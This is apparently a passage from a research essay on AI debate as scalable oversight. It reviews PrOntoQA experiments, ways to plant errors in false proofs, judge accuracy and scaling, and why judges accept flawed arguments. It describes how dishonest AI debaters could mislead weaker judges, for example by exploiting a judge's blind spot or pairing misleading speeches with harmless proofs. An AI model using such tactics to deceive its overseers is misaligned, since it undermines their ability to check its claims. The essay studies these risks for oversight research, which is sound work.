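
- **Strict proof accuracy** allows only canonical steps.
- **"Skip" proof accuracy** also allows strictly valid, correct steps that leave something out.
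- **Broad proof accuracy** allows broadly valid steps as well as canonical ones.
- **Valid proof accuracy** allows any step that is strictly or broadly valid.

Saparov and He then compared each measure with label accuracy, the share of questions on which the model answered "true" or "false" correctly. The comparison covered 48 experiments with 400 questions each. Label accuracy correlated poorly with strict and broad proof accuracy, better with the "skip" measure, and best with valid proof accuracy, the most permissive measure. They report these correlations in words and scatter plots, without coefficients. They conclude that label accuracy is a reasonable measure of reasoning ability, and that strict proof accuracy may underestimate it.

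I would put less weight on this agreement than they do.

 

The algorithm printed in Saparov and He's paper accepts any sentence it can prove from the premises, however many steps the writer left out, and it passes a proof if the gold conclusion is among the accepted sentences. Because the gold conclusion always follows from the premises, a model that writes only that conclusion, such as "Fae is not herbivorous", passes whenever the measure allows skipped steps. The two measures that allow this are the two that tracked label accuracy well, so part of the correlation comes from how they are defined. InstructGPT seldom answered so briefly, because each prompt contained eight fully worked examples, but a debater has no such examples to copy.

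Strict proof accuracy has the opposite fault, because it can reject a proof when a single step leaves something out. The gold proof of a five-step question has 11 sentences: the starting fact, then a rule and a conclusion for each step. In Saparov and He's five-step experiments with invented names, 2.4 percent of steps left something out. If such omissions fell at random, about 23 percent of 11-sentence proofs would contain at least one and could fail the strict measure for that reason. People often skip obvious steps, and a debater limited to 150 words has good reason to do so. A sensible standard for debates lies in between, and it is easy to set because the algorithm counts the steps needed to reach each sentence. An experimenter could, for instance, accept a step that omits one rule but reject one that jumps straight to the answer.

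### The false answer in the PrOntoQA debates

Kenton and colleagues gave the debaters whole arguments to defend instead of having them argue for "true" or "false". One argument was the gold proof. They made the other by copying the gold proof and negating its statements, exchanging "is" and "is not".

The prompts for the two debaters and the judge all included the question, which in PrOntoQA contains the premises, and both candidate answers. The judge could therefore compare both proofs with the premises before reading the debate.

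It is less clear how much of each proof Kenton and colleagues flipped. They write of replacing "boolean statements", and the plural suggests that they flipped all of them. The paper's sample transcripts can't confirm this, because they come from TruthfulQA and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. If Kenton and colleagues did flip every "is", the proof about Fae would change as follows.

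| Gold proof | Flipped copy | Checker's result for the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Fae is a cat | Fae is not a cat | Invalid, and contradicts a premise |
| Cats are carnivores | Cats are carnivores | Valid |
| Fae is a carnivore | Fae is not a carnivore | Invalid |
| Every carnivore is not herbivorous | Every carnivore is herbivorous | Invalid, and contradicts a premise |
| Fae is not herbivorous | Fae is herbivorous | Invalid |

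The program leaves the second line unchanged because it contains "are" instead of "is". A more thorough program would turn it into "Cats are not carnivores", which contradicts another premise.

A judge can reject the flipped copy at its first line, which contradicts the question's statement that Fae is a cat. The copy's reasoning is also invalid, because a rule about carnivores doesn't apply to Fae if she is not a carnivore. Lengthening the proof would not hide these flaws, since a ten-step copy would also contradict the starting fact in its first line.

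Suppose instead that they flipped only the last sentence. The copy would then contain the statements that Fae is a carnivore and that no carnivore is herbivorous, followed by the conclusion that Fae is herbivorous. This error is a little harder to spot, but the judge still needs to compare only the last few lines.

On either reading, a judge could identify the false answer without following the whole proof. Judges still made mistakes on these questions, as the next section describes. Their correct answers are limited evidence that they can follow a deduction, since a judge who is good at noticing contradictions might be poor at following one.

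### Three harder false arguments

A better test would use a false argument that looks like a proof but goes wrong in one place. The three arguments below are illustrations and do not come from any experiment. They use the Fae question with two extra premises. The first, "Every sheep is herbivorous", is the distractor from the previous section. The second, "Every sheep is a mammal", is an addition to PrOntoQA's usual design, and it stops a judge from dismissing sheep as unconnected to the chain.

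**A reversed rule.** The dishonest debater argues that Fae is herbivorous:

1. Fae is a cat.
2. Each cat is a carnivore.
3. Fae is a carnivore.
4. Carnivores are mammals.
5. Fae is a mammal.
6. Every mammal is a sheep.
7. Fae is a sheep.
8. Every sheep is herbivorous.
9. Fae is herbivorous.

The planted error is in line 6, which reverses the premise that every sheep is a mammal. The checker rejects this line because no series of premises leads from mammals to sheep. It also rejects lines 7 and 9, which rely on line 6, although their reasoning would be valid if line 6 were true. An experimenter who wants to locate the planted error should therefore look for the first invalid line rather than count the invalid lines.

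Any judge will notice that line 6 is absurd when it is about real animals. If the animals had invented names, the line might read "Every wumpus is a yumpus", and the judge would have to check the premises to see which way round the rule was.

Deleting line 6 creates an **unsupported skipped step**. The argument then goes directly from "Fae is a mammal" to "Fae is a sheep", and it no longer contains a false general statement for the opponent to quote. It looks just like the harmless omission in the earlier table, where "Fae is a carnivore" followed "Fae is a cat", but the premises contain a rule that fills that gap and none that fills this one. A judge has to search the premises for such a rule to tell the two cases apart. The checker does the same and marks "Fae is a sheep" as invalid because no rule concludes that something is a sheep.

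**A true but irrelevant branch.** This version keeps the first five lines and continues with "All mammals are warm-blooded" and "Fae is warm-blooded". The debater then says that "Fae is not herbivorous" is false. Every numbered line is true, and the only fault is that being warm-blooded has nothing to do with whether Fae is herbivorous.

The checker finds no invalid line here. Under Saparov and He's definitions, it should mark "Fae is a mammal" as misleading, because the argument departs from the gold proof there. A simpler safeguard is to require that the last line state the claim the debater is defending. If the debater then adds "Fae is herbivorous", the checker rejects that line as another unsupported step.

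Modus ponens never leads from true statements to a false one, so if the premises are consistent, an argument for the wrong answer must either contain an invalid line or stop before reaching its conclusion. The checker can detect both in any question of this kind, as long as it can parse the sentences.

Models make errors like these without anyone planting them. One question in Saparov and He's paper is whether Polly is angry. She belongs to a chain of invented species that includes yumpuses, and every yumpus is angry, so the answer is "true". In one attempt, InstructGPT reached yumpuses correctly but continued up the chain to rompuses. It then wrote "Rompuses are not angry", which is not among the premises, and concluded that Polly was not angry. The model gave this wrong argument a slightly higher average log probability (−0.022) than a correct attempt (−0.047). An experimenter could collect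 false arguments by sampling many attempts from a model and keeping those in which the checker finds a single original error. These would probably sound more natural than arguments written to a recipe, though the experimenter would have less control over where the error fell.

Either way, the debaters need some freedom to respond. The experimenter could fix the opening argument, including the planted error, and let the models write the later rounds. If the opening weren't fixed, a dishonest debater might drop the planted argument and defend its answer another way.

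### When neither answer has a proof

Under open-world labels, the right answer may be "unknown". When it is, what an honest debater can say depends on which two answers the experimenter offers. An example is the question of whether Dave is rough under the earlier theory, in which Dave is round, young people are smart, smart people are rough, and people who are both rough and young are blue.

If the choices are "true" and "false", both debaters defend a wrong answer, and each can correctly claim that the other has no proof. The judge has no correct verdict to give, so this pairing can't be used to measure judge accuracy.

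If the choices are "true" and "unknown", the debater defending "unknown" can honestly claim that the opponent's proof fails at a particular line, and the judge can check this by looking at that line. The debater can also honestly claim that no proof exists, but this is much harder to show, because refuting one proof doesn't rule out another and the opponent can produce a new one in the next round. A judge might reasonably wonder whether the opponent just argued badly.

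The honest debater can also support the broader claim by describing two situations that fit all the premises. In both, Charlie is young, smart, rough and blue, as the theory requires. Dave is round and nothing else in the first situation, and round and rough but neither young nor smart in the second. Neither situation breaks a rule, because the rules apply only to people who are young or smart. Since Dave is rough in only one of them, the premises don't determine whether he is rough. The judge can verify this by checking the rules once for each situation, which is manageable for a small theory.

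Saparov and He's checker could not assess such an argument, because it checks only derivations. An experimenter would need a program that tests whether a described situation satisfies every premise. The debate would also test something other than the ability to follow a proof, so results for "unknown" questions should be reported separately.

### Checking what debaters actually write

Debaters don't normally write in PrOntoQA's grammar. Carro and colleagues told theirs to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric", and Kenton and colleagues asked for "a scholarly yet assertive tone". An honest debater might write:

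> Bob would have you believe that every mammal is a sheep. But Fae is a cat, cats eat meat, and nothing that eats meat grazes.

A person can understand this, but the original parser would reject it. A cruder translation might even record "every mammal is a sheep" as the honest debater's own claim. The gold proof in the five-step question about Alex the zumpus takes only 43 words, which leaves more than 100 words for such prose in a 150-word turn.

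More recent systems use language models for the translation. *LogicGraph* (2026) comes closest to what a debate would require. It has a model extract the steps from a free-form answer, keeping the original wording, and then convert each step into a formula for Prover9, an automatic theorem prover. The model also receives the premises and the conclusions of earlier steps. This could work on a transcript after the debate, but the results would depend on whether the model translated each step correctly.

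Ansari and Liza reduce that risk by limiting their translator to the vocabulary already in the problem's formulas. The same restriction should help with PrOntoQA, where a question mentions only a few concepts and properties. Even so, some of the translations they examined didn't match the English. Those steps came from experts trying to write clear proofs, and steps from debaters trying to win would probably be harder to translate.

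Ordinary language often leaves out details a formula needs, so *SymDiag* (2026) translates each step twice, once as written and once after restating it more precisely, and flags steps where the two translations conflict. In a debate experiment, a person could review the flagged steps, but the method would miss a mistake that both translations shared.

Another approach makes the model write in a form that is easier to check. *LogicTrack* (2026) requires each step to contain the context it relies on, an explanation and a new conclusion. A model translates the step for a logic solver and tries again if the result is malformed. The solver checks the step before the reasoning continues, but a separate judge still assesses whether the explanation has a proper basis. Relying on a judge here is awkward for an experiment on judges, because the checker was supposed to provide a standard independent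 of anyone's judgment.

*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses a solver to test whether each step is valid, whether it contradicts the premises, and whether it adds anything new. "Fae is warm-blooded" would pass all three tests even though it is on the irrelevant branch. Saparov and He's utility test can detect that branch because it compares the argument with a gold proof.

In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) provide the clearest evidence of how far a model's English explanation can diverge from its formal proof. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ProverQA, a set of generated logic problems, leaving out those labeled "uncertain". The model explained its reasoning in English and also wrote a structured record of each step, which gave the step's conclusion as a formula, the rule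 used and the earlier statements the step relied on. A prover then checked the records. The model received the full reward of 1 only if its answer was right and every step passed, and 0.3 if the answer was right but some step failed.

They compared this with training that rewarded only right answers in the correct format. On the hard problems, the results were:

| Training reward | Right answer | Right answer with sound reasoning |
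|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% |
| Answer and checked steps | 93.0% | 76.1% |

The two models were almost equally good at choosing answers, but one of them usually gave unsound reasons. Checking the steps made unsound reasoning much less common, though about 17 percent of the second model's responses still combined a right answer with unsound reasoning. These figures are approximate because Chen and colleagues used another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to judge whether the reasoning was sound. They needed it because the structured records might not cover everything in the English explanation, so a response could pass every formal check and still contain a bad argument.

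The same could happen in a debate. If debaters had to attach a short proof in PrOntoQA's grammar to each speech, a program could check the proof reliably, but a debater could pair a misleading speech with a harmless proof. The experimenter would also have to hide the checker's results from the judge, who could otherwise just follow them.

An experimenter who plants the error already knows which line is false, so they can check whether the honest debater spotted it without translating the whole debate into formal logic. If the lines are numbered and each debater must name the line it is attacking, a program can search the transcript for the false line's number, such as "line 6". Someone still has to check that the objection to that line is the right one, but they only need to read a sentence or two.

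## How accurately judges of different strength decided PrOntoQA debates

Two studies have staged PrOntoQA debates before weaker judges. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared four judge models under debate, consultancy and direct answering. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues rated 13 models as both judges and debaters. Searches of preprints found no newer debates of this kind on PrOntoQA and none at all on ProofWriter or FOLIO. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) comes closest, with logic puzzles about knights, knaves and spies, but its agents argue among themselves instead of trying to convince a weaker judge.

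### Four judges and nine datasets

Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine datasets. In three, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, and a fourth combined text with images. The other five were PrOntoQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (general exam questions), and GPQA (very hard science questions). Kenton and colleagues call these five tasks "closed". The judge could see everything the debaters could, so any gap between judge and debaters is a gap in capability.

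Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. For each speech it wrote four drafts and chose the one it rated most persuasive. The debaters spoke simultaneously for three rounds. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Their accuracy roughly followed their general capability. Gemma 7B was the least accurate, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were about equal, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most accurate.

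The judges had to answer without writing out any reasoning. This could matter a great deal on PrOntoQA, where a judge must then follow the whole chain of reasoning without writing down intermediate conclusions. Kenton and colleagues also tried letting the judges reason first, but across the tasks this either made no significant difference or reduced accuracy. They suspect that the weaker judges relied on their own reasoning and disregarded the better reasoning in the transcript.

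### The result for PrOntoQA

In Kenton and colleagues' study, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine datasets, including PrOntoQA. The paper presents results for individual datasets in charts, but its text contains no accuracy figures for PrOntoQA alone. Its written comparison of debate with direct answering uses the average over the five closed tasks.

Debate's win over consultancy is unsurprising, since the consultant defended the negated proof half the time, while a debate always includes someone who defends the gold proof. Direct answering is a harder baseline to beat, because a judge working alone still sees the premises and both proofs. Debaters can improve on it only by pointing out something the judge missed when reading them.

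The average over the closed tasks cannot replace the missing comparison for PrOntoQA. If debate raised accuracy by 8 points on PrOntoQA and lowered it by 2 points on each of the other four tasks, the average change would be zero. The opposite pattern would give the same average. The tasks also test very different abilities. GPQA, for example, requires specialist knowledge, while PrOntoQA requires none.

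### The average over the five closed tasks

Debate beat consultancy on this average too. Against direct answering, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with direct answering | p-value quoted in the text | Kenton and colleagues' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower | None | Probably too weak to learn much from a debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher | 0.037 | Informative about weak judges |
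| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference | 0.1 | Informative about weak judges |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower | None | Same model as the debaters, so no gap to bridge |

The p-values come from a paired permutation test, which is possible because each judge decided the same questions under both protocols. The test randomly swaps the debate and direct-answering results on some of the questions, repeats this 10,000 times, and counts how often the shuffled data show a difference as large as the real one. For GPT-3.5, this happened about 3.7 percent of the time.

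This is weak evidence that debate helps. Kenton and colleagues set the significance threshold at 5 percent, but they tested four judges. The simplest correction for four tests would lower the threshold to 1.25 percent, and the GPT-3.5 result would then not be significant. They conclude that the two informative judges show a small advantage for debate or none.

Leaving Gemini 1.5 Pro out of that conclusion makes sense, because a test of weak judges needs a judge who is weaker than the debaters. The explanation for Gemma 7B is less secure. Elasky and colleagues found that a judge's ability to solve the problems alone did not predict whether a critic would help it. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 percent of the grid puzzles by itself, yet with a critic its score as a judge rose by 14 points. The model gpt-oss-20B solved 59 percent of the programming problems, and its score rose by a statistically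 insignificant 1.4 points. (The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones.)

Elasky and colleagues found that results depended partly on whether the judge checked the critic's claims. Gemma 7B may therefore have failed because it didn't check the debaters' arguments, even on questions it was capable of answering. This is only a possibility, since they warn that their finding doesn't apply straightforwardly to debates with two assigned sides.

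Kenton and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation for the generally poor results: judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task for the models, and some extra training would help. Developers often choose training methods by how well models answer benchmark questions directly, and users mostly ask models questions too. Nobody has tested this explanation on PrOntoQA.

Judges did about as well after one round of debate as after three. Choosing the most persuasive of four drafts did not noticeably help them, and neither did showing them six worked examples. Kenton and colleagues regard the first two results as mildly bad signs for debate, because extra rounds should give the honest side more chances to expose a mistake, and choosing the most persuasive draft roughly imitates training debaters to win.

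The result about rounds makes sense on closed tasks such as PrOntoQA, where each debater's instructions contained the opponent's answer, so the honest debater could attack the false proof in its opening speech. Elasky and colleagues found something similar: nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's initial verdict, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. A single round can therefore contain the criticism that debate is supposed to provide, although it leaves no chance to answer a misleading reply.

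Judges also tended to favour an answer because of its position in the list, and this bias was stronger in debates than under the other protocols. Kenton and colleagues randomised the order, which stops the bias from favouring the true answer overall. The bias can still lower accuracy, because a judge who leans towards the first answer will sometimes choose it when the second is right.

### Elo ratings for judges and debaters

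Engels and colleagues wanted to know how a judge's success changes as models become more capable. They used Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to predict the result of a game from the difference between two players' ratings. In their version of debate, the judge wins by choosing the correct answer and the debaters' side wins if the judge chooses the wrong one. Every model receives one rating as a judge, *E*(judge), and another as a debater, *E*(debater). The predicted probability of a correct verdict is

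*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*(debater) − *E*(judge))/400))

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the judge should be right half the time. A judge rated 100 points above the debaters should be right 64 percent of the time, rising to 80 percent at 241 points and 91 percent at 400. Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 100 points to every rating leaves the predictions unchanged. Engels and colleagues collected results for all pairings of judge and debater models, then used a program to find the ratings that best fit the results.

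Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' responses. The general ratings ran from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for a version of ChatGPT-4o. All of these models are now old. The debates lasted three rounds and used 20 questions from each of PrOntoQA, TruthfulQA, QuALITY and BoolQ. The judges were told to think before answering, unlike those in the main 2024 experiment.

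On PrOntoQA, models with higher general ratings were better judges, but they were no better at leading judges to the wrong answer, and their debater ratings stayed roughly flat. TruthfulQA and QuALITY showed the same pattern, while on BoolQ judge and debater ratings were both mostly flat.

Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a capable judge could cope with very persuasive debaters. They expected the flat line because the debaters oppose each other. When the same model argues both sides, greater skill improves both the true case and the false one, and the two effects may cancel out.

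The flat line means that stronger debaters on PrOntoQA apparently neither misled the judge more often nor helped it more. The original argument for debate implied a better result. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, stronger debaters should make the judge more accurate, and their debater ratings should fall under this scoring. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, in experiments where the judge could not read the story.

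The 2024 study points the same way for the closed tasks as a group. Kenton and colleagues computed Elo ratings for debaters, using opening speeches only and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge. Every debater did better when defending the correct answer. Yet the ratings of strong and weak debaters differed little on closed tasks, and so did the judge's accuracy. A likely reason, they suggest, is that a judge who can read the whole question depends less on what the debaters tell it. (Their formula divides by 500 instead of 400, so a 400-point lead means an 86 percent chance of winning, and their ratings cannot be set beside those of Engels and colleagues.)

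Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues report the opposite for school mathematics, where judgments tended to be better when debaters were more persuasive. They tested only five debater configurations, too few to settle the matter.

The line for judges may rise because more capable models are better at solving PrOntoQA problems on their own. The ratings come only from debates, so they don't show whether a judge used the arguments or solved the problem without them. Measuring each judge's accuracy when it answers the same questions without a debate would help separate the two.

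Speaking order is a smaller concern. These debates were sequential, and earlier work had found that this format can bias judges towards the second speaker. Carro and colleagues avoided it for that reason, though the format made no significant difference in the 2024 study.

Engels and colleagues also give a success rate of 51.7 percent for debate when the debaters' general rating is 400 points above the judge's. A judge who guessed would succeed 50 percent of the time. They calculated the 51.7 percent figure from lines fitted to their main results, which used TruthfulQA rather than PrOntoQA, and the calculation allows models to supervise one another in several stages.

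### How many questions a result needs

Twenty questions are very few. When a judge's accuracy is *a* on *n* independent questions, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

For an accuracy of 80 percent, this gives:

| Questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 20, as in Engels and colleagues' study | ±18 points |
| 128, as in Kenton and colleagues' study | ±7 points |
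| 1,540, from a question generator | ±2 points |

The formula is crude for small samples. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate, gives a range of 58 to 92 percent for a judge who gets 16 of 20 questions right. The judge's lead over the debaters could therefore be anywhere from about 60 to 420 Elo points. That range is wider than the gap between the weakest and strongest models on Engels and colleagues' general scale.

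The trend across judges is more reliable than any single judge's accuracy. Each judge faced 13 debater models, so if every pairing debated every question once, each judge's PrOntoQA rating is based on 260 verdicts. But these verdicts all concern the same 20 questions, so several unusually short or confusing proofs in the sample would affect every judge's results.

Comparing two protocols usually takes more data than measuring one, but testing both on the same questions reduces the amount needed. Suppose a judge working alone gets 98 of 128 questions right, or 77 percent. After the debates, it corrects 15 mistakes but abandons 5 right answers, ending with 108, or 84 percent. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the margin of error on the difference would be almost 10 points, and a gain of 8 points could easily be due to chance. With the same questions, only the 20 changed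 verdicts matter. Twenty tosses of a fair coin split 15 to 5 or more unevenly about 4 percent of the time, so the gain just meets the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. With 1,540 questions and the same proportion of changed verdicts, a gain of about 2 points would be enough.

Generating 1,540 PrOntoQA questions takes almost no compute, and debating them takes relatively few model calls. In Kenton and colleagues' design, each debate has six speeches, and each speech takes four drafts and presumably one more call to choose among them, which makes 30 calls to the debater model. Four judges add eight calls, four to decide the debate and four to answer directly. The total for all the questions is about 59,000 calls, little more than 1 percent of the roughly 5 million that the whole 2024 study used. Since choosing among drafts hardly affected accuracy, an experimenter could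 generate only one draft per speech and avoid most of those calls.

Adding questions reduces only the error that comes from chance. If the first line of each false proof contradicts a premise, a test with 1,540 questions will measure very precisely how often judges notice such contradictions.

### What judge accuracy can hide

Kenton and colleagues also let the model choose which answer to defend, and a judge's accuracy is least informative in this setting. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for its own answer to the question. In open debate, one debater does the same, and its opponent has to defend the other answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct answer 84 percent of the time on the closed tasks, so a judge who always agreed with the consultant would have been 84 percent accurate without checking anything.

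On closed tasks, the weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. But when the model had chosen the wrong answer, judges caught the mistake much more often in open debate. They also rejected correct choices more often in open debate. Kenton and colleagues consider catching these mistakes more important for training than overall accuracy, because a judge who approves a strong model's mistakes will reinforce them.

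A judge who always agrees gives each answer a probability of 1 after hearing an agent defend it. The agent score difference, log *p*(true) − log *p*(false), is then log 1 − log 1 = 0, which correctly reflects that the agent gains nothing by being honest.

Logarithms cause trouble when a judge is certain, because the log of zero is minus infinity. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore use squared errors for their reported results. Their formula simplifies to

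2 × (*p*(true) − *p*(false))

This version has a close connection with accuracy. Let *a* be the probability that the judge gives the true answer, averaged over the conversation with the truthful agent and the one with the liar. Then *a* = (*p*(true) + 1 − *p*(false))/2, and the agent score difference equals 4*a* − 2. The same conversion works for their debates and for a judge answering alone, and it puts their results for 100 school mathematics problems on a more familiar scale:

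| Protocol | Agent score difference | Average probability for the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 81% |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |

The judge, GPT-4o mini, was most accurate with debate, but only 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate than when it judged alone. In consultancy, letting the judge ask questions made it much easier to deceive. A stronger model might question a consultant more effectively.

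When the consultant defends each answer once, as in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, and each judge's verdict is counted as a probability of 0 or 1, the squared-error score and accuracy always rank protocols in the same order. An accuracy of 80 percent converts to a score of 1.2 in both debate and consultancy. Their PrOntoQA comparison of the two protocols therefore avoids the problem of the judge who always agrees.

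The logarithmic version can still produce a different ranking. Suppose one judge gives a truthful agent's answer a probability of 0.8 and a liar's 0.6, while another gives them 0.4 and 0.2. Both judges give the true answer an average probability of 0.6. The first judge's logarithmic score is 0.29 and the second's is 0.69, because the second judge gives the truthful agent's answer twice the probability of the liar's. An experimenter should choose a version before seeing the results.

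All of these measures are averages, which can hide a rare but serious weakness. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also reporting the worst scores a protocol produces. This would be especially useful for PrOntoQA, where a judge might reject 95 percent of false proofs overall but accept nearly every one that reverses a rule. A debater trained against this judge could learn to reverse a rule every time. Nobody trained the debaters in these experiments to win, and Kenton and colleagues note that training their models to be honest may have hampered the dishonest side.

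## Where judges go wrong inside a debate over a proof

Judge accuracy measures how often a judge chose the wrong answer, but not why. The honest debater may have argued badly, or the judge may have misunderstood a good argument, and these problems need different remedies. To find out which, Kenton and colleagues read 24 complete debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, had decided wrongly. Half were about questions from PrOntoQA and half about questions from TruthfulQA.

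### Twenty-four wrong verdicts

They traced the mistakes to these causes:

| Cause | PrOntoQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Logical error by the judge | 11 | 1 |
| Poor debating by the honest side | 1 | 2 |
| Ambiguous question, read by the dishonest side in its own favour | 0 | 6 |
| Inattentive judge, led to focus on part of the question | 0 | 2 |
| Answer depended on outside information | 0 | 1 |

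When judges in the PrOntoQA debates chose the false argument, the losing debater had often correctly identified its flaw. More skilful debaters would probably not have changed many of these verdicts. Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on lies being easier to refute than to tell, but a refutation only helps if the judge can recognise it.

On TruthfulQA, the judge was clearly at fault in three of the twelve debates, and the other nine mistakes began with the question or with the honest debater. If both sets are fair samples of the judge's mistakes, chance alone would produce a difference as large as 11 to 3 only about three times in 1,000. PrOntoQA's design probably explains the difference, because its premises have only one reading and outside facts are irrelevant. This makes failures on PrOntoQA easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that debate works better there, because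 Kenton and colleagues read only debates that had gone wrong.

Twelve cases are too few to establish how common each cause is. The 95 percent Wilson interval for 11 out of 12 runs from about 65 to 99 percent. Kenton and colleagues write that the losing debater "often" found the flaw but don't give a count. The judge was also the same model as the debaters. Nobody has published a similar reading of the weaker judges' mistakes, which matter more for supervision and might have different causes.

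Reading only lost debates can also make good criticism look useless. Suppose the honest debater names the flaw in 90 of 100 debates and the judge decides 80 of those 90 correctly. Someone who read only the losses would see the judge disregard good criticism 10 times, although it had usually led to the right verdict.

The debaters criticized each other so much because they were instructed to. Kenton and colleagues told both debaters to list the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument in the second round, and to answer the criticisms they had received in the third. The dishonest debater therefore had to find fault with the gold proof. The judge saw accusations from both sides and could tell the true from the false only by checking them against the premises.

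It is also unclear how much of the judge's reasoning the readers could see. The paper doesn't say whether the 24 transcripts came from the main experiment, in which the judge gave only its answer, or from the variant in which it explained itself first. Without an explanation, a reader can see that the judge chose the wrong side of a clear argument, but can't tell which step it misunderstood or whether it considered the objection.

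### Four causes of a wrong verdict

A false argument with one planted error would show more precisely where a judgment went wrong. If a judge accepts such an argument, there are four possible explanations: the honest debater missed the error, the honest debater described it badly, the judge made a mistake when checking a good objection, or the judge ignored the objection.

The false argument about Fae from the section on checking steps can illustrate all four. Its planted error is line 6, "Every mammal is a sheep", which reverses a premise. Line 8 correctly repeats the premise that every sheep is herbivorous. The experimenter has stored the premises, the gold proof, the number of the false line and the premise it reverses. Suppose the judge wrongly decides that Fae is herbivorous and gives a short explanation.

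| Cause | Honest debater's objection | Judge's explanation | Stored facts that identify the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The debater missed the flaw | Line 8 is wrong, because cats eat meat | Line 8 is one of the premises | The false line is 6, and line 8 is on the list of premises |
| The debater named it badly | Line 6 is wrong, because Fae is a cat | A cat can still be a mammal | The objection has the right line number but doesn't mention the reversed premise |
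| The judge checked it wrongly | Line 6 reverses the premise "Every sheep is a mammal" | The premises do connect sheep with mammals, so line 6 holds | The step checker marks line 6 as invalid |
| The judge ignored the objection | Line 6 reverses the premise "Every sheep is a mammal" | Every line leads naturally to the next | The false line's number is in the objection but not in the explanation |

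When the debater misses the flaw or describes it badly, the judge's reply to the objection can be sound even though the verdict is wrong. The judge is still partly at fault, since it has the same premises and could have found the error in line 6 itself. But the debate gave it no useful help, and the remedy would be a better debater. If the judge checks a good objection wrongly, it needs to reason better. If it ignores the objection, clearer instructions might be enough, such as requiring it to rule on every line a debater disputes.

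The hardest errors to tell apart are a wrong check and an ignored objection, because a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict. To separate them, the experimenter could ask the judge in a fresh conversation whether "Every mammal is a sheep" follows from the premises. A wrong answer would suggest that the judge can't check this line, while a right answer would suggest that it can but failed to during the debate. The experimenter could also delete the objection from the transcript and ask for a new verdict. If the judge's probability for each answer hardly changes, the objection had little influence.

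Some evidence suggests that the first test will be informative. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) found that models often made logical errors in their proofs that they rejected when shown the inference by itself. However, these errors were in the models' own proofs, and a judge reads arguments by others.

A judge can also wrongly reject a valid line of the gold proof after a false accusation. The stored facts are enough to detect this error too, because every line of the gold proof is valid. If the judge's explanation calls one of these lines unsupported, the judge has checked it incorrectly, and the transcript shows whether the dishonest debater suggested that mistake.

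Eleven of the 12 PrOntoQA failures were mistakes by the judge, but the published analysis doesn't separate wrong checks from ignored objections. The false proofs were negated copies of the gold proofs and probably contained several false lines, so the honest debater may not have had just one flaw to name.

### Can a judge find the faulty step alone?

A judge that can reliably find the first faulty step in a proof by itself doesn't need a debater to point it out. Researchers have measured this ability without debate. *FaithSieve* (2026), a paper on mathematical proofs, defines the task in general terms. The model receives a problem and a proof with steps *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, and must either answer "correct" or give the number *k* of the first erroneous step. Binary accuracy is the share of proofs that the model rightly accepts or rejects. Exact accuracy also requires the right *k* when the proof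 is flawed.

The difference can be large, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou found when they gave 24 models 300 proofs in propositional logic, half of them flawed. The proofs had a median length of 29 lines and used a simple formal notation that names the rule applied at each step and allows temporary assumptions. An automatic theorem prover generated 38 of them, and the researchers inserted random errors into some of these. Language models generated the other 262 and made their own mistakes. When a model rejected a proof, its answer counted as correct on the full task only if it identified the same first error as an automatic checker.

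These are the results for six of the models. The last column is calculated from the two scores, assuming both come from the same answers.

| Model | Right about whether the proof is correct | Also names the first error | Flawed proofs rejected for the wrong reason, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% | about 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92% | about 9 |
| o3 | 92% | 82% | about 30 |
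| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 65% | about 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 47% | about 51 |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% | about 84 |

GPT-4o did no better than chance at recognising correct proofs, and when it rejected a flawed proof, it usually misidentified the flaw. The strongest models rarely made either mistake. An experimenter using one of them as a judge would need much harder proofs for the debaters to have anything useful to say.

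The comparison with PrOntoQA is loose. These proofs are longer and use more rules, which makes them harder to check, but formal notation removes the vagueness of English, and nobody was trying to mislead the model. Some of the errors, such as applying a rule to a formula of the wrong shape, have no counterpart in PrOntoQA.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also checked whether models judge their own proofs more leniently, a concern when one model is both judge and debater. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no sign of this. o3 accepted its own flawed proofs at a rate 33 percentage points higher than flawed proofs by other authors, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.066).

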